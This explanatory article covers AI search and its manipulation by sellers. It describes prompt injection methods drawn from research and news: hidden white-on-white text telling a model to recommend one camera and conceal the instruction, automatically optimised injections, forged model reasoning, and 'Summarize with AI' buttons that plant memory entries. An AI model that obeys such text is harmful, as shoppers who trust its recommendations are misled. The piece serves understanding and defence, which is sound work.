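# Prompt injection as a way to manipulate AI search answers for marketing

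## How AI search builds an answer, and why sellers try to influence it

AI search answers a question by retrieving web pages and having a language model write a reply from them, usually with links to the pages. Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews work this way, as do Perplexity and the search functions in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Older search engines return a list of links for the user to choose from, but AI search returns a few paragraphs that may name two or three products to buy. A seller whose product is missing may never get a visit.

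In response, some sellers rewrite their own pages, some plant praise on forums, and some use prompt injection, which is text that a language model should treat as content but follows as an instruction.

Google's AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users worldwide, according to Mohan (2026), a Google vice president, in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S*. EMARKETER's *The GEO Playbook* (2026) reports over 106 million users of generative AI search in the United States.

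### One question, step by step

Suppose a shopper asks for the best camera under $500.

The software first determines whether to search the web. A language model can answer from its training data, but questions about buying usually trigger a search. In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026), whose company sells AI-visibility services, examined 80 real ChatGPT prompts. Eighteen of the 23 commercial prompts triggered web searches, compared with 2 of the 55 informational ones. The difference is large, though the sample is small.

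Next, a model rewrites the question into several searches. Google calls this query fan-out, and its guide for website owners gives the example of a question about a weedy lawn, which becomes separate searches on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The camera question might become searches for budget cameras in 2026, reviews of small mirrorless models, and a particular brand. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) repeatedly sent 651 questions about US home internet to ChatGPT and Gemini through their programming interfaces, which show the searches. ChatGPT wrote about four searches per question, adding the current year to 23% of them and a brand the user had not named to 28%. Two runs of the same question on the same day shared under 3% of their searches, so a seller cannot know in advance which words to match.

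The searches go to an index, a stored and searchable copy of the web, which returns a ranked list of pages. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches, although about half came from websites that did appear there. Similarity in meaning predicted a page's rank better than shared keywords did, but neither predicted it well.

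Software then extracts some or all of the text from the listed pages. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024), which tested the AI search of Bing and Perplexity, notes that the model may receive whole pages or only snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each result. Thirteen promotional words make up a good part of a snippet but very little of a full page. When *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) added promotional text to copies of complete Reddit threads, that text made up at most 4% of the thread. But a full page includes everything the seller wrote, while the search engine chooses which words go into a snippet.

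The language model receives the extracted text, the operator's standing instructions (such as to be brief and link to sources), and the shopper's question as one sequence of tokens. Tokens are the units of text the model processes, usually short words or fragments of longer ones. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, so it limits how many pages the model can use for an answer. Labels in the sequence mark which text came from the operator and which from the web, but only the model's training leads it to treat instructions and quoted text differently, and prompt injection exploits this.

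The model then writes the reply, one token at a time, and attaches links to a few of the pages it consulted. In Chen and Koudas's runs, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its own list and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. Some of that advantage comes from order alone. When Chen and Koudas showed the model eight sources in rotating order, it cited the same source in 60% of answers if the source came first and in 43% if it came last. Order had no such effect on Gemini's model. They ran small, cheap versions of both models, so the exact figures may not carry over to the flagship models.

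Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, because the system retrieves documents and the model generates text from them. RAG keeps answers current and gives readers sources to check, but the model can still draw on what it learned in training. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not, none of the cited pages mentioned the brand.

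### Deep-research agents and assistants with memory

A deep-research agent runs this sequence many times for one question. In the usual design, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a coordinating agent plans the work and assigns parts of it to other agents. Those agents search and save their findings as notes, which shape the next searches and the final report. The camera shopper gets several pages of comparison with references, and the repeated searches give a seller's page many more chances to turn up. Zhang and colleagues found that on many topics the searches keep returning the same few pages, including forum threads.

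An assistant with memory stores notes about the user, such as a hobby or a favourite brand, and adds them to the context of later conversations, whereas an ordinary search leaves nothing behind when the shopper closes the window. Google is taking its search in this direction. In Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), its chief executive listed "personal intelligence" among the capabilities the company is adding. With memory, two people can ask the same question about cameras and get different answers, and a sentence that gets into the notes can bias replies to later questions.

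### Retrieval, citation and recommendation

A seller can try to influence whether the system retrieves a page, cites it, or recommends the product, but success at one does not guarantee the others.

In Chen and Koudas's runs, ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned, and this held for all 22,315 links it gave. They also studied why ChatGPT cites some pages of a website more than others. How often a page appeared in its search results and how high it ranked there accounted for 32% of the variation. Fourteen features of the page itself, including its length, headings and match to the questions, accounted for 2.8%.

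A model can recommend a product without linking to its page, so Nestaas and colleagues scored citation and recommendation separately. Zhang and colleagues counted the reverse case, in which a report cited a page carrying promotional text but never named the product.

AI recommendations also depend on a brand's reputation. Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT identical product descriptions under different brand names, and told it that the names were random and carried no information. The same description reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. A famous camera maker can therefore appear in an answer without any help from the web, while an unknown one needs evidence that the search can find. A cited third-party page that named the company raised the odds of a mention about fortyfold for small business-software vendors, compared with about fourfold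 for the big internet providers, which helps explain why marketers care so much about reviews and forum threads.

### What sellers stand to lose, and what they spend

Marketers call it "zero-click search" when a user reads the answer and visits no website. In a survey of 142 brand and agency professionals for Digiday's *Marketers optimize GEO strategies amid the effects of zero-click search*, 37% said AI had reduced their companies' search visits from people in the early stages of shopping. If users don't visit, sellers are left competing mainly for a mention in the answer.

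Marketers now put about 24% of their search or content budgets into AI visibility, and 82% allocate at least something, according to a finding by the marketing agency Fractl reported in Digiday's *By the numbers*. An earlier 2026 poll of 205 executives and managers by Scribewise, another agency, found that only 55% had such a budget, as reported in Digiday's *Marketers shift growing shares of search spending to GEO*. Both agencies sell content marketing, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Paid advertising is separate, and EMARKETER forecasts that US advertisers will spend $2.08 billion on AI search ads in 2026, double the year before.

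### SEO and GEO

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing web content so that it ranks higher in search results. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that the SEO industry is worth more than $80 billion a year. Practitioners call methods "white-hat" if search engines accept them and "black-hat" if search engines prohibit them. Nestaas and colleagues give descriptive web addresses and text descriptions of images as examples of accepted practice, and keyword stuffing and link farming as examples of prohibited practice. Keyword stuffing is cramming a page with likely search terms, and link farming is building networks of pages that exist to link to one another.

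Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it more often. Google doubts that GEO is a separate discipline. It advises website owners to continue with ordinary SEO and ignore supposed tricks such as creating special files for language models, splitting pages into small chunks, and rewriting text for machines. It also warns that creating a page for every likely fan-out search, mainly to manipulate Google's answers, violates its spam policy.

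Chen and Koudas's data support about half of that advice. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18% more citations across websites, but not when compared with other pages of the same website, because popular websites, which AI search cites more anyway, are also the ones that use such blocks. A title or paragraph that closely matched the questions people ask was still associated with more citations, roughly 15% for each standard deviation of closer match. A page's position on Google poorly predicted whether ChatGPT retrieved it, and was hardly better at predicting what Gemini retrieved, even though Gemini searches through Google.

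The old division between accepted and prohibited methods also doesn't clearly cover attacks on rivals. Nestaas and colleagues know of no clear black-hat method in ordinary SEO for pushing a rival down. A language model that compares products from their descriptions, however, can take in text that disparages a competitor. Practitioners interviewed for Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* already worry about rivals doing this, though some think it would be very hard to do against an established brand.

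### The paper that named GEO

The term "generative engine optimization" comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023). Because an AI answer has no ranked list of results, *GEO* measures a page's visibility by its share of the answer's words. It adds up the words in the sentences that cite the page and divides by the words in the whole answer. If a sentence cites several pages, its words are split among them. The main version also gives later sentences less weight by multiplying each sentence's words by e^(−p/n), where p is the sentence's position and n is the number of sentences. In a ten-sentence answer, the first sentence keeps about 90% of its weight and the last about 37%. The scores are then rescaled so that those of all the pages cited in one answer add up to 100%.

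They gathered 10,000 questions, only a tenth of them about buying or doing something, and held back 1,000 for the test. For each question they took the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, write an answer from them. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again. The average scores from Aggarwal and colleagues were these:

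| Edit to the page | Share of the answer (%) |
|---|---|
| No change | 19.3 |
| Add quotations | 27.2 |
| Add statistics | 25.2 |
| Make the prose more fluent | 24.7 |
| Add references to sources | 24.6 |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 |
| Adopt an authoritative tone | 21.3 |
| Add unusual words | 20.5 |
| Stuff with keywords from the question | 17.7 |

The best edit raised the score by 41%, which the paper's headline gives as "up to 40%". The page's share of the answer rose from a fifth, about the share expected for one of five pages, to a little over a quarter. Keyword stuffing, an old black-hat tactic, did worse than leaving the page unchanged. On Perplexity, a commercial product, adding quotations raised the score by about a fifth.

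Because the score is a share, a gain for one page lowers the combined score of the others. When Aggarwal and colleagues edited all five pages at once, adding references more than doubled the score of the page that Google had ranked fifth and cut that of the top-ranked page by 30%. They saw this as good news for small websites, but it also means that part of the main reported gain depends on competitors not editing their own pages.

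The edited page was also always among the five, so the experiment tested only the writing step. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* that researchers have since run most GEO tests on supplied text or on retrieval systems they built themselves. Leaving out live retrieval is a large omission, because Chen and Koudas attribute much of what gets cited to retrieval. Researchers have only recently begun to test how much editing a text improves its rank in live products.

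Aggarwal and colleagues measured visibility but not accuracy. In one of their examples, the rewriting model added a 70% rise in robot use to a passage that had contained no figures, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. When Kong and colleagues applied the same statistics edit to 80 invented products, an automated checker flagged all 80 descriptions for numbers that contradicted the product's specifications or had no basis in them. A seller who uses software to make this edit and does not check the result will publish false claims without intending to deceive anyone.

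## What prompt injection is and what it is not

Prompt injection occurs when a language model follows text as an instruction when it should only treat it as material to read. Suppose a shopper asks an assistant to compare cameras, and a seller's page includes a line telling the model to put its camera first. The model should treat that line as material, like the price and sensor size, because the shopper asked for the comparison, not the seller. Prompt injection has occurred if the model puts the camera first because of the line; if the model ignores it, the seller has only attempted prompt injection. People use the term for both cases, so counting web pages with such lines doesn't measure how many assistants followed them.

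The definition does not require an attacker. In 2024 a developer built a chatbot that answered questions from a software manual belonging to Simon Willison, the programmer who had named prompt injection two years earlier. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it replied in the voice of a witty gerbil. The chatbot's search always returned the closest match, however poor, which in this case was a set of release notes. The notes included an example command telling a model to play a gerbil, and the chatbot's model followed it. Willison (2025) calls the episode accidental in *Prompt injection*, a running collection of his posts.

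### Why a model can obey a web page

Labels called role tags divide a model's input into the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages, and the output of tools such as web search. The operator's instructions are supposed to outrank the user's requests, and the model should use web pages as information without following any instructions in them. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in April 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed training models to respect this ranking.

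Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models learn these roles. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the tag's own effect. Then they ran the probe on a conversation about gardening that included the model's step-by-step reasoning. On average, the probe gave the reasoning an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning with the correct tags in place, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in the tag for user messages. In that last case, it gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text. The probe's results followed the style of the writing and hardly changed with the tags.

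Web pages reach a model under the tag for tool output. When Ye and colleagues put text that sounded like a user's request under that tag, the probe still rated it 79% to 88% likely to be the user's in three of the models they tested. This confusion also affected the models' behavior. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out private data, the success rate was 2% where the probe measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most.

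They also forged reasoning in the model's own style and placed it in outside text, along with a harmful request. The models complied 61% of the time. When another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but lose the style, compliance fell to 10%.

These experiments involved dangerous requests and stolen files, on OpenAI models from 2025, so they don't directly measure what a seller could achieve. Plain fake commands without forged reasoning succeeded only 0% to 2% of the time on all but one model. Ye and colleagues say a model could resist any wording if it registered that the text came from a web page. They think current models instead rely mainly on matching text to attacks they met in training, which protects them only against familiar ones. If so, an order to favour a camera may get through more easily than an order to send out passwords, because it looks much less like a known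 attack.

Making models less obedient in general would not be a good fix. Willison points out that models are useful because they follow instructions, and that the hard part is telling good instructions from bad ones.

### The name, and the comparison with SQL injection

Rijo reports that Preamble, an AI security company, privately disclosed prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". The vulnerability became public that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and output a joke phrase, and the model followed it. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection.

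SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A poorly written website might build a query by pasting a visitor's input into a prewritten command. If the visitor types a punctuation mark that closes the field, followed by a command to delete the list of users, the database runs the visitor's command as well as the website's. Goodside's translation prompt had the same weakness because it joined the developer's instruction and the user's sentence into one string.

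SQL injection can be reliably prevented with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. Willison hoped that language models would get something similar, with one slot for instructions and another for data. He soon learned that one OpenAI model already had two slots and still followed instructions placed in the data slot. In April 2023 he added a note to his post saying the idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the models of the time.

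In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or compares. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can detect suspicious text, train the model to rank its sources, or mark outside content. These methods make attacks less likely to succeed, but they try to add a distinction that the technology lacks, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

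David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to limit what a fooled system can do, for example by denying it sensitive tools while it processes emails from strangers.

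That advice fits agents that can use email and payment cards better than it fits AI search. A shopping answer may involve no tools beyond the search itself, but shoppers trust it, so a biased sentence does harm as soon as it appears. Willison wrote in 2024 that the risk is limited when an application has no private data and no tools, giving the example of a translation app that starts talking like a pirate. That understates the risk for a system that people consult before spending money. OpenAI's head of information security, whom Willison quotes, has listed biasing an agent's opinion while shopping as one of attackers' simpler aims.

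### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Goodside's translation trick was direct injection, in which the person typing to the model is the one subverting it. A few days after Willison's post, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. This kind of direct injection mainly embarrasses whoever runs the software.

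In indirect injection, someone places the instruction in outside content, such as a web page, and the model processes it while serving another person. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account. They compared feeding retrieved text to a model with running code from a stranger, and described several routes by which an instruction could arrive:

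- It can wait on a web page or in a social media post until a search retrieves it. They noted that an attacker could use SEO to help this along.
- It can arrive unasked, for example in an email that an assistant processes.
- The attacker can trick users into entering it themselves, for example by slipping it into text they copy from a website and paste into ChatGPT.
- A short instruction can tell the model to fetch a longer one from somewhere else.

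Microsoft's Bing Chat had a sidebar in the Edge browser that could read the page a user had open. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. The possible harms they listed included search chatbots that deliver undisclosed advertisements. They also observed that the attack needs less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, which would give people an economic reason to use it.

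An early prompt injection with a commercial message was a joke. In October 2023, Goodside gave GPT-4 an image that looked like a blank white square and asked what was written in it. Off-white text in the image instructed the model to say it didn't know and to mention a sale at Sephora, a cosmetics chain, and the model did both.

Jailbreaking means getting a model past its built-in safety rules, for example so that it explains how to make napalm. The user is normally the one who wants the forbidden answer. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. By his definition, prompt injection requires a prompt that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text.

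Many people don't use the term as Willison does. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes prompt injection as a user wording a request so that it overrides the model's safety rules. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used catalogues of AI attacks, OWASP's and MITRE's, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison suspects that it is too late to correct the usage.

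In marketing, prompt injection is easy to tell apart from jailbreaking, because a shopper who jailbreaks their own assistant does nothing for a seller. Marketers' injections are nearly all indirect, and the user is a victim rather than a participant. The difference still matters to anyone buying protection. Willison warns that a filter trained on jailbreaks may block a request for a napalm recipe but let through an instruction to forward a company's sales figures. An instruction to praise a camera would be even less conspicuous.

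### Four questions to ask of a suspect text

SQL has a fixed grammar, and a database either executes a command or rejects it. A language model responds to ordinary prose in any wording, and it may follow a line in one answer and ignore the same line in the next. David C warns developers not to rely on blocking known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. The lack of a fixed grammar also means that some texts fall between a command and an enthusiastic sales pitch. Four questions help to sort them.

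Whether a text is addressed to an AI system proves little about whether it is prompt injection. Some web pages include text addressed to AI systems, for instance to ask them not to copy the site, and the gerbil command was not addressed to the chatbot that followed it.

**Does it give the model an instruction?** For prompt injection, the text must tell the model what to do, such as rank a product first, leave out a rival or store a preference. "Buy now" doesn't count because it instructs the customer. Of the four questions, the definition depends only on this one.

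**Is it hidden from people?** Rijo lists several ways to hide text, including white text on a white background, comments in a page's code, elements positioned off the screen and zero-width characters. Hiding text suggests that its author did not want visitors to read it, but it does not make the text an instruction. Walsh (2026) recalls in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that website owners used white-on-white text as an SEO trick on ordinary search engines 25 years ago. Some text that most visitors never see is legitimate, such as image descriptions.

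Whether a text is prompt injection doesn't depend on whether it is false. An instruction to list one camera first makes no factual claim, so it can't be false, while a fake review can be entirely false without instructing the AI to do anything.

| Text | Addressed to a machine? | Instructs the model? | Hidden from people? | False? | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-on-white text telling the model to recommend one product | Yes | Yes | Yes | It need not claim anything | Yes, if the model obeys |
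| A greeting to the model, followed by praise for a product | Yes | No | Sometimes | Depends on the praise | No, but a close call |
| A visible note asking assistants to mention a warranty | Yes | Yes | No | No, if the warranty exists | Yes, in a mild form |
| An unsupported "best in the world" | No | No | No | Impossible to check | No |
| A fake forum review | No | No | No, though its author is disguised | Yes | No |
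| A publisher's benign guidance for AI summaries | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes by mechanism, but harmless |
| A prompt pre-filled behind a button | Yes | Yes | Mostly, inside the link | Depends on the claim | Disputed, because the user submits it |

The greeting is a close call because it contains no information about the product, so it could help the product only by changing how the model processes the praise that follows. This is plausible, since Ye and colleagues found that a plain statement about who is speaking can change which role a model assigns to a text. Running the same page with and without the greeting would test this. The text contains no order, so it falls outside prompt injection, but it is still preference manipulation, which covers any text written to make a model favour one option over its rivals.

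The warranty note contains a polite instruction that the shopper may even welcome. But a good assistant might mention a long warranty anyway, so nobody could tell from the answer whether the note made a difference. To find out, an experimenter would have to replace the note with a plain statement of the warranty and count again how often the assistant mentions it.

When Google searched the public web for injected instructions, it found site owners asking AI summaries to add relevant context, and it classed these requests as benign. It added that the same technique could easily turn malicious if the instruction inserted misinformation or sent users to another site. Defining prompt injection only as an attack would exclude benign instructions like the publisher's guidance. But the model handles benign and malicious instructions in the same way, and training it to ignore instructions from web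 pages will make it ignore the helpful ones too.

The pre-filled prompt fits the definition least well. Some "Summarize with AI" buttons open an assistant with a request already written. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reports that Microsoft researchers found companies adding instructions to remember them as a trusted source. The text reaches the model as the user's own message, so a model that obeys it is behaving correctly and is not confusing roles in the way Ye and colleagues measured. Willison's definition involves outside text joined to the user's request, but here the text is the request. The website has deceived the user, who clicked without knowing the full wording. This matches the third route that Greshake and colleagues described, in which the attacker tricks the user into delivering the instruction, and The Decoder also calls it prompt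 injection. Better training would not help much here, but an assistant that showed the whole prompt and waited for approval might.

### False articles mistaken for injection

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an article on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that does not exist. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating the claim. The article contained no instructions to any model, but people have described it in terms that suggest a technical attack. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* credits Germain in its full headline with "hacking AI", and Futurism's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* calls the method an exploit. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026)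 treats it as training data poisoning. In an online discussion of the story, a reader called it prompt injection.

Training data is the text a model learns from before its release. Germain's article worked within 24 hours because, as Futurism explains, the systems search the web for answers that their training data lacks. An answer that depends on live search can change once the page is gone from the index, but a falsehood learned in training can persist until the company retrains the model.

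Germain came closest to addressing the chatbots in a later edit. Their answers had sometimes included a note that the ranking might be a joke, so he added a line stating that it was not satire, and the notes then seemed to stop. The line is false and influenced the answers, but it contains no instructions.

A model that ignored every instruction in web pages would still repeat the hot-dog ranking, because it is designed to pass on the information they contain. Defending against false articles requires weighing sources, for instance by checking whether an independent source confirms the claim. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled by Germain's article, according to Futurism. Fact-checking does not stop an instruction to list one camera first, because the instruction contains no factual claim. A company that uses one name for both problems may buy a defence against one and assume that it also covers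 the other. Pillar Security complains that some vendors encourage this by promising "prompt injection protection" without specifying what it covers.

The difference also affects who is to blame. A seller who hides an order to a model can hardly defend it as information for customers, since customers were never meant to see it. A false article also misleads human readers, and would be dishonest even without AI search. Operators bear some responsibility in both cases, but for different mistakes. Under David C's definition of prompt injection, developers make the error by mixing untrusted content with their own instructions and then treating the output as if a firm boundary separated the two. In the hot-dog case, the systems gave too much weight to one personal website.

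Using the term "prompt injection" loosely can also implicate innocent people. Google scanned the public web for injections, starting with well-known injection phrases, and most of the matches were harmless. Many came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles that quoted the phrases to explain them.

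## Hidden instructions on web pages: how they work and what tests found

Suppose a camera seller hides a line on its page telling AI systems to recommend its camera and leave out the others. Writing the line takes a minute, but it affects a shopper only if several things all happen:

- AI search retrieves the page for the shopper's question.
- The software that extracts the page's text keeps the hidden line.
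- The model obeys the line.
- No filter removes the line, or the whole page, along the way.
- The answer looks normal enough for the shopper to trust it.

Suppose AI search retrieves a page for 30% of relevant questions, extraction keeps the page's hidden instruction 80% of the time, and the model follows the instruction 25% of the time when it is in the context. The instruction then works for 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.06, or 6% of relevant questions. A researcher who puts the text straight into the model's context skips the first two steps and measures 25%. These numbers are made up, but they show how a strong laboratory result can mean a weak effect in the field. A filter that caught half of the remaining cases would lower the 6% to 3%.

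The multiplication works only if each figure is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, because the steps affect one another. For example, adding an instruction to a page can make search less likely to retrieve that page. The seller's gain is also smaller than 6% if the model would have recommended the camera in some of those answers anyway. Even a low rate can be worthwhile to a seller, though, because the line costs almost nothing to add and 6% of 10,000 questions is 600 answers.

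### The experiments of 2024

Nestaas and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested hidden instructions on commercial AI search products. They put 50 dummy pages about invented cameras, books and news stories on their lab's domain and added injections to some of them. One camera page had white text in the smallest font size that told the model to recommend only that camera and not to mention the message. Some injections imitated the formatting of the search software's own messages, presumably to look more official than ordinary web text.

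The dummy pages ranked too low for a normal search to find them, so the researchers named the products in their questions and told Microsoft's Bing Copilot to look for them on the lab's domain. This method assumes that retrieval succeeds, and few shoppers would phrase a question that way. However, it kept the fake products out of other people's search results.

When Copilot compared two similar invented cameras, it recommended both every time. After a prompt injection was added to one camera's page, Copilot recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. It had already recommended that camera every time, so the whole difference came from recommending the other one less often.

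Nestaas and colleagues then had invented cameras compete with real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. An injection raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras, which made up for their lack of reputation. One answer can recommend several cameras, so the rates need not add up to 100%.

They also ran a test without naming a domain. In a footnote on their lab's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, they placed an instruction to describe that page as the only reliable source about the lab. They asked Perplexity about the lab ten times with each of three models. With each model, it read the page in seven or eight of the ten runs and repeated the claim every time. Copilot made the same point in its own words in all five runs. This is the most realistic of their search tests, but the GitHub page already ranked near the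 top in searches for the lab's name, and a camera seller faces far more competition.

An injection on one page can also promote something on another. The researchers invented a newspaper and put an instruction on a different news page telling Copilot to cite only that newspaper. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for injections on a product's own page. The comparison is a little unfair because the instruction had to suppress every other newspaper at once. When it targeted a single story, it worked about as often as the product injections. It was most effective on the last page Copilot read, so a top search position isn't always best for an attacker. In 80% of successes, Copilot didn't mention the page that contained the instruction, which would make it easy for a seller to deny involvement.

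The same methods worked on plugins, add-on functions that an assistant can call to do things like fetch news. The assistant chooses among plugins based on descriptions written by their makers. With a manipulated description, a news plugin was up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as its competitors, and its selection rate sometimes rose from 0% to over 90%. Calling the plugin the best news source on the internet had little effect, but wild accusations against other providers worked well, even without an explicit instruction to the assistant.

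Nestaas and colleagues reported the problem to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft responded by adding more protections, so the Copilot figures describe a product that has since changed. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), the Nestaas study is still the strongest published demonstration across several systems.

### An automated search for injections

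Nestaas and colleagues used simple injections and didn't search for the strongest ones. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) automated that search in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*. They collected manufacturers' web pages for 50 kinds of product, with eight brands of each, and asked models to write a recommendation covering all eight. A product scored eight points if the model mentioned it first and one point if it came last. For each kind of product, they tried to promote the product with the lowest average score.

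A second model wrote a candidate injection, saw how the first model ranked the product, and wrote improved versions. The software kept the best candidates and repeated the process. In one case, a tablet that GPT-4 Turbo had usually placed in the bottom half of its answers began to come first consistently. The average gains were these:

| Model | Average places gained | Share of the possible gain |
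|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.4 | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.0 | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.0 | 96% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.1 | 76% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.9 | 54% |

The last row shows how well the injections transferred to a commercial product. The researchers put edited copies of the pages on their own server and gave the links to Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model that could open web pages. They reused the injections they had found for GPT-4 Turbo, so the gain of almost three places came without any tuning on Perplexity. But providing the links guaranteed that the model would look at the pages. The researchers also repeated each injection 15 times on its page without hiding it, arguing that a website owner could easily hide the text. The test therefore measured whether the model followed the injections, but not whether it would find the pages itself or whether hidden injections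 would work.

GPT-4 Turbo was easier to manipulate than the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. Pfrommer and colleagues suggested that stronger models, which attend more closely to the documents they read, might be even more vulnerable. Newer tests contradict that suggestion for plain instructions.

In December 2024 the *Guardian* tested hidden instructions on ChatGPT's search function, which was then open only to paying customers. According to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, the newspaper built a fake page of camera reviews and asked ChatGPT about the camera. ChatGPT's answers matched the fake reviews. When the page also contained a hidden instruction to be positive, ChatGPT assessed the camera positively even though the visible reviews were negative. Jacob Larsen, a security researcher whom the *Guardian* consulted, saw a high risk that people would build websites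 purely to deceive chatbots, but thought OpenAI could partly solve the problem. The test used a real product, but one fake page is not enough to estimate a success rate.

### Whether the page is retrieved

Apart from the GitHub footnote, these tests assumed the page would be retrieved. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when retrieval is not guaranteed. They built a shopping search over Amazon product listings. A search engine picked ten listings, a language model ranked them and kept the best five, and the same model then recommended three. The researchers edited listings that normally came tenth and would not have reached the final step without an edit.

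One of the edits was a fixed instruction telling the model to drop its task and favour the listing. When the researchers skipped the search step, the product was among the three recommendations 41% to 46% of the time, depending on the search method. With the search step included, it managed 12% to 17.5%. For the search method based on keywords, the losses were as follows:

1. The search engine still retrieved 50.5% of the edited listings.
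2. The model put 15.5% of them in its best five.
3. It recommended 12%.

The instruction had diluted the product description, so the listing looked less relevant to the shopper's question.

Texts that a model had written and revised for each product did much better, with final success rates of 40% to 54%. Pfrommer and colleagues' method, one of these, fell from about 57% to 40% once search was included. Another did slightly better with search than without, because its text repeated the shopper's question and so ranked higher in the results. Yin and colleagues class all of these as prompt injections, although one of the methods produces reviews, and a fake review need not contain an instruction. Strings of odd-looking tokens, which other researchers had tuned mathematically against a model, succeeded less than 2% of the time.

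The experiment used only one small open model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers picked partly because it is easy to manipulate. The 12% to 17.5% range for plain instructions may therefore be too high for commercial products, which use stronger models and can also factor in ratings and sales.

However, a page may not need to rank very high. When Nestaas and colleagues asked Copilot about popular topics in 2024, half of its searches included at least one page from outside Bing's top ten. A seller on the second page of ordinary results could still get text into the model's input.

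Attackers can also target retrieval itself. In *Someone Hid It!*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to make other people's documents disappear from search results. Many search systems turn each document and question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is usually similar for documents on the same topic. They then retrieve the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The researchers had a model guess questions that a document might answer, then searched for about ten extra tokens that would move the document's embedding away from the embeddings of all those questions.

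They did this on their own model, without knowing the real questions or having access to the search systems they were attacking. On six of the seven open retrieval models they tested, the added tokens still cut the share of relevant documents that reached the top 25 by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points. The effect on the seventh, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, was negligible. Adding a re-ranking model doesn't help, since it only re-orders the documents that the search returns.

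The tokens don't instruct anyone to do anything, so this is not prompt injection, but it could matter commercially. Anyone can comment on a forum thread, so a seller could try to hide a thread that praises a rival by posting the tokens in a comment. The method is much less promising for self-promotion. In a small test, Li and colleagues tried the reverse, getting an economics document retrieved for unrelated questions. The share of questions for which it reached the top 50 rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%. They also doubt that the method would help a page rank higher in results where it already belongs. They didn't test live search products.

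### Whether the hidden text survives extraction

Before a model reads a web page, software usually strips out most of the page's code and layout, including text colour. White-on-white text therefore often reaches the model as ordinary text. Text hidden elsewhere in the page gets through less reliably.

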